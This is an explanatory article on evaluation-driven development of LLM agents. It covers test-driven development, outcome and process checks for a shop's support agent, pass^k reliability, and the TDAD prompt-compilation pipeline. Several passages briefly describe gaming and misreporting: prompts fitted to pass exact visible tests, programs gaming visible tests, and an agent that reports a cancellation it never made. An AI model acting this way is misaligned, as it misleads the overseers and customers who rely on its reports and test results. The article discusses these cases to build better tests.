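# Evaluation-driven development of LLM agents: benchmarks as specifications, and feedback on results and on steps

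## Test-driven development and the evaluation of agents

In evaluation-driven development, developers building software around language models write the evaluation first and use its results to decide what to change next. The method applies mainly to agents, which are large language models (LLMs) combined with software that lets them call tools, such as a database query or a web browser, and act over many steps. It descends from test-driven development, an older practice for ordinary programs. Agent developers still test early and often, but several assumptions of test-driven development fail for language models.

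In test-driven development (TDD), a programmer begins by writing a test for behaviour that does not exist yet. The test is a small program that runs the code on a given input and compares the result with the expected one. For a program that scores bowling, an early test might require that twenty balls without a hit give a score of zero. The programmer runs the test, sees it fail, writes just enough code to make it pass, and then tidies the code (refactoring) while rerunning all the earlier tests to make sure nothing broke. Programmers call this cycle red-green-refactor, after the colours in which testing tools display failure and success.

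*Causal Factors, Benefits and Challenges of Test-Driven Development* (2021) contrasts test-driven development (TDD) with test-last development, in which programmers write tests to verify a finished feature. *A Comparative Case Study on the Impact of Test-Driven Development* (2017) classes TDD as a development technique rather than a testing technique, because the failing test determines what code comes next. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term for work in which a relevant test fails before the code exists, then passes, and keeps passing while the programmer improves the code's structure. Much work with language models adopts only part of this process, for instance by putting tests into a prompt.

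Behaviour-driven development (BDD) extends TDD to people who do not program. Developers and future users describe the behaviour they want as scenarios in ordinary language, usually in the form Given, When, Then. For example, given a customer who has not proved her identity, when she asks to cancel an order, then the order stays open. A developer can turn such a scenario into an executable test, or a person or a model can read it and judge whether the software complies. Liang and colleagues distinguish these two uses because tests and judgments provide different kinds of evidence.

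### Test order and step size

Advocates of TDD usually attribute its benefits to writing tests before code. *A Dissection of the Test-Driven Development Process* (Fucci, Erdogmus and colleagues, 2016) examined whether the benefits come from that order or from working in small, even steps.

The researchers studied 39 professional developers at two companies, a Finnish security firm and an Estonian provider of online entertainment platforms. In five-day workshops, the developers learned both TDD and an incremental test-last method, in which the programmer also works in short cycles but writes each test after the code. They worked alone on three programming tasks: steering a vehicle on a grid, scoring a bowling game and extending a concert recommendation system. A plug-in logged their edits and test runs and divided the log into cycles, each ending with a successful test run. The researchers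 pooled 82 complete records, each covering one developer on one task, whichever method the developer was supposed to follow.

Each record yielded four measures of process. Granularity was the median length of a cycle in minutes, and uniformity the typical deviation from that length. Sequencing was the percentage of cycles that began with a test, and refactoring effort the percentage that went into tidying. For quality, Fucci and colleagues took the share of their own acceptance checks that the developer's code passed, averaged over the features the developer had tackled. Productivity was the percentage of all checks passed per minute of work. They then fitted regression models, starting from all four measures and removing those that added too little. The final model for quality was:

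quality = 77.7 − 0.34 × cycle length − 0.43 × deviation in cycle length − 0.25 × refactoring percentage

Sequencing dropped out of the models for both quality and productivity, but cycle length stayed in. Shortening cycles from about 50 minutes, the longest median in the data, to the average of eight was associated with a gain of about 14 points in quality, while shortening them below the customary five to ten minutes brought little further gain.

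This evidence is weaker than a controlled experiment would give, because nobody assigned the developers a cycle length, and better programmers may work in shorter cycles. The models left over 85% of the variation in both results unexplained, and the coefficient for uniformity was not statistically significant. Refactoring may appear harmful because the plug-in could not distinguish pure refactoring from refactoring mixed with untested new code. Fucci and colleagues cite some support for the main finding from two controlled experiments by Pančur and Ciglarič, who kept the step size comparable and also found no effect of test order.

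The developers in the study knew all the requirements at the start, and the requirements never changed. Fucci and colleagues note that writing tests first may help people discover missing requirements, a benefit their design could not detect. This limit matters particularly for agents, because their builders often start with only a rough idea of what the agent should do. The study therefore gives builders a reason to make small changes and measure each one, but it leaves open whether they gain anything by writing the evaluation first.

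### A support agent and a cancelled order

A customer might tell an online shop's support agent that she no longer wants a parcel. The agent can cancel the order with the tool cancel_order, but the shop's policy requires it to verify a customer's identity before making any change to an account. For this it has a second tool, verify_identity, which takes an account number, four digits and a postcode. The two tools and the rule come from *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (Rehan, 2026). The setting resembles the retail half of *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark in which a second language model plays the customer.

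Most of the vocabulary for testing such an agent appears in Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. A task is one test case with defined inputs and success criteria. Here it consists of the customer's request, her details, a database with an open order, and a condition for passing. Each attempt by the agent is a trial. The trace, also called a transcript or trajectory, is the full record of a trial, with the messages, reasoning, tool calls and tool results. The outcome is the state of the environment when the trial ends. If the agent tells the customer that her order is cancelled but the database still lists it as open, the outcome is an open order. The harness is the software around the model (prompts, tools, memory and control loop). A trial tests the model and harness together, so either can cause a failure.

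A grader scores the trial, and it can be code, a model or a person. Code is fast, cheap and reproducible, but it can reject a valid solution that its author did not foresee. A language model used as a grader, called an LLM judge, can handle free text and assess whether the agent explained the refund clearly. But its verdicts vary between runs, and developers must calibrate them against human ones. Human verdicts are the standard, but they are expensive, so people usually grade only samples. In the shop, code might look up the order, an LLM judge might rate the tone, and a support manager might read twenty traces a week to check whether the judge is reliable.

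Much of agent evaluation depends on the distinction between outcome and process, which two checks in code can illustrate. An outcome check queries the database after the trial and passes if the order's status is "cancelled" and no other record has changed. A process check searches the trace and fails the trial if cancel_order appears without an earlier, successful call to verify_identity. If the agent cancels the order without verifying the customer, the outcome check passes because the database is in the correct state. Only the process check detects the fault, which would let strangers cancel other people's orders. If the agent verifies the customer and reports success but never calls cancel_order, the process check passes and the outcome check fails.

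Yao and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their own benchmark, which compares the final database with the one correct final state and checks the agent's replies for required information. An agent can pass both checks and still break the policy, for example by processing a return that the customer never explicitly confirmed. Anthropic's example refund task therefore combines several graders: a check that the ticket is resolved and the refund processed, a list of required tool calls that includes verify_identity, a judge's rubric for empathy and clarity, and a limit of ten turns.

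Process checks can also be unfair. If the shop had already verified the customer when she logged in, an agent that relied on this would fail a check that requires another verification call. The check makes sense where the step matters in itself, as proof of identity does, and less sense where the step is only one of several good routes. Developers face the same choice in training, where they can reward single steps as well as results. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes outcome-oriented measures, which treat the agent as a black box, from process-oriented measures of abilities such as tool use and planning. Rehan uses the term "outcome tests" differently, for tests that examine the agent's response, for instance for leaked personal data, and not the final database.

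### Fixed requirements and single right answers

Xia, Lu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Evaluation-Driven Development of LLM Agents* that TDD and BDD make assumptions that don't hold for agents, including that requirements are explicit and stable. Users of the support agent will make requests that nobody wrote down, such as cancelling two orders when one has already shipped, or cancelling an order only if the refund arrives before Friday.

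This somewhat overstates the rigidity of TDD, whose practitioners add tests gradually and can revise their aims between cycles. But they do need a requirement precise enough to write as a test and stable enough to last for one cycle. Such a requirement can be hard to get for agents. Anthropic observes that two engineers who read the same initial specification may interpret differently how the agent should handle edge cases, and that writing the evaluation tasks forces them to resolve the difference. Vague requirements are therefore a reason to write evaluations early and to expect to rewrite them.

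TDD also assumes that each input has one right result. A unit test typically compares a value with an expected value. But an agent can tell a customer that her order is cancelled in many different words, and in some fields the substance of a good answer varies too. Xia and colleagues worked on an assistant for tax professionals, where several pieces of advice may be defensible depending on how much risk the client will accept.

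Benchmark designers can restore a single right answer with extra work. For τ-bench, Yao and colleagues wrote the simulated customer's instructions so that the conversation could vary but the shop's policy allowed only one final database state. They ran each retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and checked the tasks with low success rates for ambiguity. A designer's idea of the right answer can still be too narrow. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5, given a flight-booking task in the successor benchmark τ²-bench, found a loophole in the airline's policy and reached a better solution for the customer. The benchmark scored the trial as a failure.

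Pass/fail grading can still be useful. Xia and colleagues list binary results among the weaknesses of TDD for agents, but one of the practitioner accounts they draw on, from the company Cognition, pairs a pass/fail verdict with a detailed critique. A developer gets a clear decision from the verdict and a hint about what to fix from the critique.

### Repeatable behaviour

Rerunning a test on unchanged code normally gives the same result, so if a test fails before an edit and passes after it, that is good evidence that the edit worked. Language models, however, usually sample their output at random from likely continuations, so an unchanged agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next.

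Agents vary more in some parts of a run than in others. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, gave agents identical requests repeatedly and scored how far the runs agreed, with 1 as full agreement. The choice and order of tools scored 0.87 on average, and the arguments passed to the tools only 0.69. Differences in arguments had no significant relation to success, but differences in the sequence of tools did. Correctness was 90.2% in conditions with consistent sequences and 61.2% in those with inconsistent ones. In the shop, an agent that sometimes skips verify_identity is a much bigger problem than one that words the reason for a cancellation differently each time.

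Two measures describe success over repeated trials. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k trials succeeds, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all k succeed. If the support agent handles a cancellation correctly in 75% of trials, and the trials are independent, then for three trials:

pass^3 = 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 ≈ 42%

pass@3 = 1 − 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25 ≈ 98%

With a single trial, pass@k and pass^k are equal. As k grows, pass@k rises towards 100% and pass^k falls towards zero. Pass@k suits work in which someone can generate several attempts and pick a good one, such as writing code that tests can verify. A shop's customers can't choose among several attempts, so pass^k is the relevant measure for them.

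Yao and colleagues, who introduced pass^k, also showed how to estimate it from a limited number of trials. If an agent succeeds at a task in c of n trials, the estimate is the number of ways to choose k of the successes divided by the number of ways to choose k of the trials. For k = 3, six successes in eight trials give 20 all-successful triples out of 56, or about 36%. Cubing the observed 75% success rate would give 42%, but this method overestimates pass^k on average when trials are few. For a whole benchmark, they average the estimates over tasks.

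Averaging across tasks needs care because tasks differ in difficulty. In the original τ-bench experiments, OpenAI's GPT-4o passed about 61% of retail tasks in a single trial, but its pass^8, the chance of passing the same task in all eight trials, was about 25%. If every task had a 61% chance of success, pass^8 would have been only about 2%. The model must have passed some tasks almost always and others rarely, which can't be inferred from the 61% alone.

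Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate these two sources of variation. For M tasks with N trials each, the variance of the average pass rate is:

variance = (variance between tasks + average of p(1 − p) / N) / M

Here p is an individual task's true chance of success. More trials reduce only the term containing N, which is the noise from run to run. To learn how the agent would do on tasks outside the suite, a developer needs more tasks, and the formula assumes that the suite is a fair sample. Fifty tasks, run once each with an average pass rate of 75%, give a standard error of about six percentage points, so a prompt edit that raises the score by three points may have done nothing. If the developer only wants to know whether the edit helped on those same fifty tasks, repeated trials can measure its effect as precisely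 as the budget allows.

Newer models still often fail to repeat their successes. In *E-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-step work in software products that gives no partial credit, Kimi-K3 reached a pass@3 of 87.62% and a pass^3 of 58.82%, and GPT-5.5 reached 82.97% and 57.59%. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports experiments with five repeats per task, in which only 12 of the 24 tasks with at least one success succeeded every time. The experiments also showed that a single recorded run can mislead. Tasks with a recorded success tended to score lower when repeated, while those with a recorded failure tended to score higher. These shifts nearly cancelled out, so the overall average barely changed even though results on individual tasks did.

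In test-driven development of an agent, one trial per task is not enough to accept or reject an edit unless the edit's effect is very large. Even when the agent hasn't changed, a task with a 75% success rate will fail one run in four, and a task with a 25% success rate will pass one run in four by chance.

### Testing that ends at release

Programmers who practise TDD finish their tests before they ship the code, and they expect a program that passed to keep working. Xia and colleagues say this assumption also fails for agents, because an agent's users, knowledge sources and surroundings keep changing after release. They propose evaluation-driven development as the successor to TDD and BDD and compare the three as follows.

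| | TDD | BDD | Evaluation-driven development |
|---|---|---|---|
| When evaluation takes place | Before release | Before release | Before and after release |
| Requirements | Static, explicit | Defined by stakeholders | Evolving with context |
| Form of evaluation | Unit tests, pass or fail | Acceptance tests from user scenarios | Continuous, with several kinds of metric |
| Source of feedback | Developers | Stakeholders | Live monitoring, people and AI evaluators |
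| Adaptation after release | No | No | Yes |
| Suitability for agents, in the authors' judgment | Low | Moderate | High |

The last row is an opinion, not a measurement, and it comes from the method's proposers, who may judge it too favorably. The process model that accompanies the table is more substantive. The support agent can illustrate its four steps.

Developers begin with an evaluation plan based on the users' goals, legal and company rules, and the agent's design. They rank the risks, placing a cancellation for the wrong person well above a clumsy apology. Next they assemble test cases from public benchmarks, domain documents, experts and, where real data is scarce, synthetic examples. Third, they evaluate the agent offline, under controlled conditions before release, and online, in real use afterwards. They assess both final results and intermediate products such as plans and tool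 outputs.

The fourth step uses the findings to change the agent. Some changes happen while the agent runs. It can switch to an alternative if a tool keeps failing, or update its memory if a user corrects it. Others wait for redevelopment, when the team may rewrite prompts, repair tools, add a safeguard, rearrange the architecture or, where necessary, retrain or replace the model. In the shop, if the live traces show repeated unverified cancellations, the team might rewrite the description of the cancel_order tool or change the tool's code to block them. It can then turn the trace of each case into a new task. Xia and colleagues warn that too many adjustments at runtime can destabilise the agent, but they give no rule for how many are too many.

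The model is derived from a literature review of 134 academic sources and 27 tools, frameworks and platforms. The main search dates from June 2024, with some later additions, so most of the material is older than today's agents. In 93% of the academic sources, evaluation took place only before release. Only 29% of them reported using the results to improve the design, compared with 81% of the industry sources. Two thirds relied mainly on aggregate scores such as overall accuracy, from which a developer can learn that something is wrong but seldom where. This last figure should be treated with some caution because the paper gives identical counts for whether a source evaluates the model or the whole system, and the two findings may not be independent.

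Xia and colleagues tested the model modestly, on an assistant for Australian tax professionals that looks up official guidance before it answers. Tax experts helped write the test cases, and the evaluation exposed redundant look-ups and irrelevant citations, which the team then addressed. But the researchers took part mainly before release, and trials were run in a simulated environment instead of in real use. They report no scores from before and after the changes and no comparison with a team that worked differently. They also compared the model with a few published accounts by practitioners, which were consistent with it. The case study shows that a team can follow the steps up to release, but it did not test evaluation after release that feeds back into the design, which is the part that most distinguishes the model from TDD.

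### Agents built by tests and agents that write software by tests

The acronym TDAD refers to two different ways of combining test-driven development with agents. In Rehan's TDAD, Test-Driven AI Agent Definition, the product is an agent. One coding agent turns a written specification into tests, and another edits the support agent's prompt and tool descriptions until the tests pass. Alonso, Yovine and Braberman (2026), in *TDAD*, use the acronym for Test-Driven Agentic Development, in which an agent writes ordinary software. Their tests check the code the agent produces, and the agent's own definition need not change. Liang and colleagues also distinguish the two, since one revises a system prompt and the other controls damage in code edits.

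Alonso and colleagues measured how instructions to follow test-driven development (TDD) affected regressions, meaning tests that had passed before an agent's edit and failed after it. They gave Qwen3-Coder 30B, a model that runs on consumer hardware, 100 real bug reports from open-source projects. Without special instructions, the agent broke 6.08% of previously passing tests. When told to follow TDD, it broke 9.94%. When it also received a map of which tests belonged to which source files, so that it could find and run the ones at risk, the rate fell to 1.82%.

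The gain was narrower than it appears from the percentages. The share of edits that broke at least one test did not fall (30.2% without instructions, 33.3% in both other conditions), so the map reduced the extent of the damage more than its frequency. The agent with the map also resolved slightly fewer bugs (29% against 31%) and more often submitted no edit. Still, telling the agent to write tests first did not help by itself, because it lacked information about which tests to run. Test order had similarly dropped out of the models for human programmers.

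Alonso and colleagues combined the two activities in one project. Tests guided the agent's work on the code, and an automatic loop used the results to revise their own tool. As it did so, the tool's instructions to the agent shrank from 107 lines to 20. The share of resolved bugs roughly quadrupled, though on a subset of only ten tasks.

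## From a written specification to tests and a prompt

The support agent and its two tools come from Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD), a method that applies test-driven development to agents almost step for step. Rehan calls what its coding agents do compilation, with the specification as the source code and the prompt as the finished program. The comparison is loose, because a compiler follows fixed rules, while the tests and the prompt here vary from run to run. But it describes the division of labour well, since people maintain the specification and don't edit the prompt by hand.

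Rehan tried the method on SpecSuite-Core, a benchmark of four specifications. One describes the support agent, and the others describe an agent that answers business questions by querying a database, an on-call assistant for software outages, and an agent that approves expense claims.

### What the specification contains

The specification is a structured text file that lists the agent's tools, their arguments and the ways they can fail. It also ranks the policies to show which one prevails in a conflict. For the support agent, protecting personal data ranks highest, followed by verifying identity, checking that the customer's plan allows the change, and asking for confirmation. The agent therefore refuses to give out the social security number on file, even to a customer who has proved her identity.

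A decision tree describes what the agent should do in each situation. For example, when a customer wants to cancel an order, the agent asks for any missing identity details and refuses if verification fails. If verification succeeds, it looks up the account and the plan's rules. If the plan doesn't allow cancellations or the order is too old, the agent refuses and explains why. Otherwise, it asks the customer to confirm and calls cancel_order only if they say yes.

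The agent must also end each turn with exactly one call to a tool named respond. The call contains a decision from a fixed list, the agent's position in the decision tree, the evidence it relied on and the message for the customer. Tests can read these fields directly, so they need no LLM judge to interpret free text. But the decision field is only the agent's account of what it did, so a test still has to compare it with the tool calls in the trace.

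Two other parts of the file help with testing. The first clarifies vague terms with examples. The database agent, for instance, must ask a question first if a request is ambiguous. Without examples of ambiguous requests, one test might require a question in reply to "top customers" while another requires an immediate query, and no prompt could pass both. The second part lists faults that the tests must be able to detect.

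### Dividing the work between process and outcome tests

The main rule for TestSmith, the coding agent that writes the tests, is that it must be able to cite the clause of the specification behind every expectation. It goes through the decision tree and writes a basic test for each end point. It then paraphrases the customer's message, which should not change the support agent's behaviour. It also writes pairs of cases that differ in one condition, such as whether verification succeeded, where the behaviour should change. For the first version of the support agent, this typically produced 47 tests for development and 45 held-out tests.

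Unlike τ-bench, TDAD scripts the customer's messages, and its tools return prepared results. The agent under test is therefore the only part that can behave differently between two runs. However, the scripted customer can't answer a question that TestSmith's script doesn't cover.

Process tests can require verify_identity before cancel_order, and they can also check that cancel_order is never called if verification fails or the customer has not confirmed. Researchers disagree about how far tests should prescribe the order of tool calls, but here the policy requires this order.

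Outcome tests examine the response and can check that the decision field contains the right value, that any figures come from tool results, and that the message reveals no personal data. For the last check, TestSmith puts a unique made-up value in the customer's record, such as the social security number 999-00-1234. If that value appears in the message, the agent has leaked it.

Process tests would miss an agent that verifies the customer, cancels the order correctly and then reads out her social security number. But they matter more in TDAD than in benchmarks that check the final state, because TDAD's tools return prepared results. There is no real order database to inspect after the trial, so the evidence that a cancellation took place has to come from the trace.

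### Editing the prompt

The second coding agent, PromptSmith, runs the visible tests and groups the failures by cause, such as missing identity checks or tools called in the wrong order. It picks the largest group, makes the smallest edit that should fix it and runs the tests again. Fucci and colleagues found that similarly short cycles were associated with better code among human programmers. In Rehan's experiments, PromptSmith was limited to six rounds.

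When fewer than ten tests fail, PromptSmith enters an inner loop and reruns only those tests, for up to eight attempts. This takes seconds instead of minutes. But an edit made in this loop can break a test that passed before, and PromptSmith will not detect the failure until the next full run.

PromptSmith can also rewrite the descriptions of the tools, which the model reads alongside the main prompt. The specification describes verify_identity only as a tool to verify user identity. PromptSmith can expand this description to explain that the agent must call the tool before any cancellation or change of address, which details it needs, and what to do if verification fails. Rehan argues that such descriptions often teach an agent when to use a tool better than the main prompt does, but the experiments do not separate the effects of the two.

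Other researchers also treat tool descriptions as text to optimise. *JTPRO* (2026) adjusts them together with the global prompt, without changing the tools' names or interfaces. *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use* (2026) trains a model to improve descriptions and tests it on tools that were not in its training data. A long loop may not always be necessary, since *A Single Rewrite Suffices* (2026) found that one rewrite by a language model captured most of the available improvement in a production system where an agent chose among packaged skills. But that study measured only whether requests reached the right skill, and the support agent must also follow policies over several turns.

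The loop ends as soon as the full visible suite passes once, which is a weak criterion for an agent that behaves randomly. Suppose the agent handles each of 47 tests correctly 99% of the time, and the tests are independent:

chance of passing all 47 in one run = 0.99^47 ≈ 62%

PromptSmith may therefore keep editing a prompt that was already good, or stop at a weaker one after a lucky run. Rehan recommends running each ordinary test ten times before release and requiring a 90% pass rate, and running tests of identity checks and personal data 50 times with no failures. The experiments did not include these repetitions. Even 50 clean runs leave some doubt, because an agent that fails nearly 6% of the time would still pass all 50 about one time in twenty.

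Repeating trials also multiplies the cost. *AgentAssay* (2026) proposes basing the number of trials on how much an agent's behaviour varies, and reports that stable agents need four to seven times fewer trials.

### Guards against prompts that merely satisfy the tests

A prompt can pass a test without producing the behaviour the test is meant to check. For instance, PromptSmith could add a rule for the exact sentence in which the test customer asks to cancel. Rehan uses held-out tests, deliberately faulty prompts and a revised specification to guard against this. PromptSmith never receives the results of these checks during the loop, so they can expose a narrow prompt but can't improve it.

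Held-out tests make up 30–60% of all tests. TestSmith generally makes the basic test for each branch visible and holds back the paraphrases and paired cases. It adds boundary cases, such as an order exactly at a refund threshold. PromptSmith works in a container without access to the held-out files and can't change the visible ones.

These tests can show whether a prompt works for other wordings and nearby cases. *SpecBench* (2026), a harder benchmark for coding agents, has visible tests that check features one at a time and held-out tests that combine them as real users would. The difference between the two pass rates grows as tasks become more complex. In a comparable test for the shop, a customer might cancel one order, change the address for another and ask for her stored phone number in the same conversation. The held-out tests in TDAD are mostly variations on the visible ones, so a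 high pass rate on them is weaker evidence that an agent is ready for real customers.

A low pass rate can also have more than one cause. *Countdown-Code* (2026) points out that a program which passes visible tests and fails hidden ones has not necessarily gamed the visible tests, and looks for direct signs of gaming, such as values copied from those tests. In TDAD, a held-out failure could come from a prompt fitted too closely to the visible tests, an oversight, or a mistake in the held-out test, since a model wrote that too.

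For production use, Rehan suggests moving failed held-out tests into the visible set and running the loop again. This makes good use of the failures, but the team then needs new held-out tests, because the old ones are no longer hidden from PromptSmith.

The idea of using faulty prompts comes from mutation testing, in which developers put small faults into a program and count how many the tests detect. Each faulty version is called a mutant, and the tests kill it if at least one of them fails. The method assumes that competent programmers write nearly correct programs, and that tests that catch simple errors will also catch more complex ones. *Test vs Mutant* (2026) has one language model write tests and another write mutants, and it relies on these assumptions when it limits each mutant to a single changed line.

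Changing one symbol in a prompt would rarely have a predictable effect, so TDAD starts from a fault described in words, such as skipping the identity check. After PromptSmith has finished, a third coding agent, MutationSmith, rewrites the prompt to introduce that fault. It has not seen the tests. It then runs a separate probe to confirm that the agent's behaviour has changed. If five attempts fail, the fault drops out of the calculation. The visible suite runs on the remaining mutants:

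mutation score = mutants that fail at least one visible test / mutants whose fault took effect

In the first version of the on-call assistant, all seven faults took effect and the tests caught six, for a score of 6/7, or about 85.7%. With so few mutants, one missed fault lowers the score by 14 points. Under the exclusion rule, the same tests would have scored 6/6, or 100%, if MutationSmith had been unable to introduce the seventh fault. The rule excluded about 13% of the intended faults across the experiments, and Rehan acknowledges that this may overstate the quality of the suites.

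Another reason to discount high scores is that TestSmith receives the specification, which includes the list of faults, so it can apparently read in advance which faults its tests will have to catch. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) describes a stricter arrangement for ordinary programs, in which the model that writes the faults sees the tests and must produce a subtle bug that passes them. A larger test suite then confirms that the bug is real. Each confirmed bug reveals a specific gap in the original tests, whereas TDAD mainly confirms that the tests cover faults somebody had already thought of.

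To simulate a change of requirements, each agent gets a second version of its specification with two or three coordinated changes, usually including a new tool. For example, the support agent must now flag abusive messages before it deals with the request. PromptSmith starts from the old prompt and gets only tests for the new version. The finished agent is then run on first-version tests for behaviour that should not have changed, and the share it passes is the regression safety score.

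### The 24 runs

Rehan ran the pipeline three times on each version of the four specifications, generating new tests every time. All roles used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025. A run succeeded if the agent passed every visible test within the budget. The pass rates below are averages over successful runs.

| Agent | First version: successful runs | First version: held-out pass rate | Revised version: successful runs | Revised version: held-out pass rate | Regression safety |
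|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support | 3 of 3 | 97.6% | 2 of 3 | 62.5% | 94.2% |
| Database questions | 3 of 3 | 96.6% | 2 of 3 | 88.3% | 98.7% |
| On-call assistant | 2 of 3 | 95.2% | 2 of 3 | 80.3% | 97.3% |
| Expense approval | 3 of 3 | 99.2% | 1 of 3 | 81.8% | 100% |
| All | 11 of 12 | 97.3% | 7 of 12 | 77.7% | 97.2% |

The first versions did well. Their starting prompts had passed between 0 and 90% of the visible tests, so the loop clearly helped an agent pass these tests. Rehan says the loop also raised held-out pass rates, even for carefully written starting prompts, but doesn't report those rates from before the loop. It is therefore hard to judge how much of the 97% came from the loop and how much a capable model would have achieved with the specification pasted into its prompt.

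The revised versions succeeded in 7 of 12 runs, against 11 of 12 for the earlier versions. This difference could be chance, since a gap that large would arise about 15% of the time if both versions were equally hard. The fall in held-out pass rates is more convincing because it appeared for all four agents. In one of the two successful runs for the revised support agent, the finished prompt passed every visible test but only 51.1% of the held-out ones, so a team that looked only at the visible results would have released that agent with confidence.

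The averages also exclude the runs that failed, five of them for the revised versions. Those runs may have produced weaker agents, although in the four with usable logs, the agent missed only one or two visible tests and passed between 94.7% and 98.1% of them. The 78% is thus the expected held-out rate for a revised agent that has passed all its visible tests, and a team starting the process can't count on getting that far.

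Regression safety of 97% looks surprisingly high beside a held-out rate of 78%. This is probably because the revised specification keeps most of the old rules, so its visible tests also cover much of the old behaviour. PromptSmith therefore gets some warning when it damages that behaviour, even though the old tests themselves are held out. The gap between the two rates also suggests that many of the held-out failures concern the new requirements.

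Successful runs cost $2.32 on average for first versions and $2.81 for revised ones, and each version took about 30 to 60 minutes. If failed runs cost as much as successful ones, a successful revision would cost about $4.80, including the failed attempts. That is cheap compared with an engineer's time, even if a team repeats the process several times and keeps the best result.

Rehan did not remove the guards one at a time to learn what each contributes, or compare TDAD with other prompt optimisers, such as DSPy. The four decision trees have only 10 to 14 nodes each, and larger agents may behave differently.

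Using one model for every role is a more basic concern. If Claude Sonnet 4.5 misreads a clause, it may write the same mistake into the visible tests, the held-out tests and the prompt, and all the tests will pass. Separate sessions and restricted files prevent the roles from copying one another, but they don't prevent a shared misunderstanding. There is some evidence that the choice of test writer matters. *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026) tested four ways of prompting across ten model configurations and found that the choice of model affected mutation scores about 3.9 times as much as the choice of prompt. An obvious next experiment would be to have a different model write the tests.

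### Surviving faults and conflicting tests

The visible tests for the first versions missed two faults. In one of three runs, the database agent could invent numbers without failing a test. In both successful runs, the on-call assistant could skip its runbook, the written procedure for an outage, without failing a test. The assistant's specification requires advice to come from the runbook, but TestSmith failed to test this properly.

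Rehan notes that the suites for the revised versions caught both faults and attributes this to better coverage. But TestSmith writes every suite from scratch, and a surviving fault does not automatically lead to a new test. To benefit from mutation testing, a developer has to write a test for each surviving fault.

Of the five failed runs for revised versions, two failed because TestSmith wrote conflicting tests, and three because PromptSmith used up its budget. Edits often oscillated, with one fixing a test but breaking another, and the next reversing the damage. Rehan traces this to ambiguous wording in the specification, which allowed two tests to require incompatible behaviour.

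The support agent's specification contains wording that could have this effect. In the first version, an agent that denies a cancellation should explain the reason and offer a ticket, which would pass the case to a human. One test might require a call to create_ticket, and another might forbid it because the customer has not accepted the offer. In the revised version, the agent offers the ticket in its message after a denial and does not create one. The reply "I think so" also no longer leaves room for interpretation, because it does not count as confirmation and the agent must ask again.

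Rehan expects that a larger budget or clarification by a person would fix most of the failed runs. More attempts may help if PromptSmith hasn't found the right edit yet, but no number of attempts will satisfy two contradictory tests. Random variation can also look like oscillation. Developers can tell the cases apart by running the unchanged prompt several times. If a test passes on some of these runs and fails on others, the agent is unreliable on that task. If each edit reliably makes one test pass and the other fail, somebody should check whether the clauses behind them conflict.

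Rehan also proposes letting PromptSmith send a conflict back to a new session of TestSmith, which would see the specification and a summary of the failures but not the prompt or the held-out tests. This could fix a badly written test. But if the specification itself supports both readings, the model can only guess which one the shop wants, whereas human engineers writing the tests can ask the shop.

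### Requirements that nobody wrote down

Tests derived from a specification have the same gaps as the specification. TestSmith's rule that every expectation needs a clause behind it keeps the model from inventing requirements, but also from filling in missing ones. If the specification does not cover a customer who wants to cancel two orders when one has already shipped, there should be no test for that case. The held-out tests and the listed faults come from the same file, so a perfect score on both would not reveal the omission.

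*Benchmarking LLM Agents for Behaviorally Adequate Test Generation from Software Requirements* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures a similar problem in ordinary software. The researchers collected 5,086 requirements, written as Given, When, Then scenarios, from eight open-source projects, together with the developers' tests. Coding agents had to write a test for a requirement without seeing the code that fulfils it. The researchers then ran each test on the real code and on faulty versions of it, using a subset of 2,051 requirements to avoid near-duplicates.

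The configuration with the highest pass rate, OpenAI's Codex CLI running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, produced a test that passed on the correct code for 82.8% of requirements. Only 33.8% of requirements got a test that also caught every fault the developers' test caught. The passing tests caught 91% of those faults on average, but most of them missed at least one. When a passing test missed a fault, it had usually run the faulty code but checked the result too loosely. GPT-6 Sol cost about five times as much per test as the DeepSeek model and did no better.

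Qi and colleagues examined 200 of the incomplete tests and traced 90–99% of them, depending on the configuration, to information missing from the requirement. Often the requirement described a starting situation that a test could set up in several ways. In other cases it included only part of the expected result. In one project, the scenarios listed a few fields of a server's reply, while the developers' tests compared the whole reply. Only 9 of 320 passing tests for these scenarios caught all the faults.

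These figures don't transfer directly to TDAD. Its specifications are more explicit than most requirements, with a decision tree and examples for vague terms, and its score counts a fault as caught if any test in the suite fails. Qi and colleagues also use a strict standard, because a test can miss some of the developers' faults and still follow a reasonable reading of the requirement. But they did show that better wording helps. When one of them rewrote 17 requirements in plain language to state what the developers' tests checked, the number of complete tests rose from 2 to 14. For 60 requirements with unclear starting situations, it rose from 25 to 36.

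The person who made those clarifications could look up the missing details in the developers' tests. In 120 of the 200 incomplete tests, the agent could have found the information in the project's files, such as prepared test data. A team specifying a new agent usually has neither source and discovers many of its unstated requirements only when the agent does something nobody wanted.

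## Growing a test suite together with the agent

In its January 2026 guide, Anthropic recommends growing a test suite largely by turning an agent's unwanted actions into new tasks. Developers start with the checks they already make by hand before a release, then go through the bug tracker and the support queue, giving priority to the failures that affect users most.

A task built from a failure should lead two experts working separately to the same verdict on a trial, and its description should make clear everything the grader checks. Anthropic also advises writing a reference solution, a known answer that passes all the graders, to prove that the task is solvable.

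### Capability and regression suites

Suppose the shop's support agent handles simple cancellations well but usually fails when a customer wants to cancel one order and redirect another. The simple cancellations belong in a regression suite, where the pass rate should stay close to 100% and any drop is a warning. The combined requests belong in a capability suite, where the pass rate might start at 20%. Developers edit the agent to raise the capability pass rate, and rerun the regression suite to check whether their edits broke anything. Once the agent handles combined requests reliably, the developers move those tasks to the regression suite and write harder ones.

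Anthropic doesn't specify the pass rate at which a task should move to the regression suite. One successful trial is too little evidence, and even five in a row can mislead, since an agent that passes a task 70% of the time will pass five straight trials about one time in six. A team that moves tasks too early will get false alarms from its regression suite.

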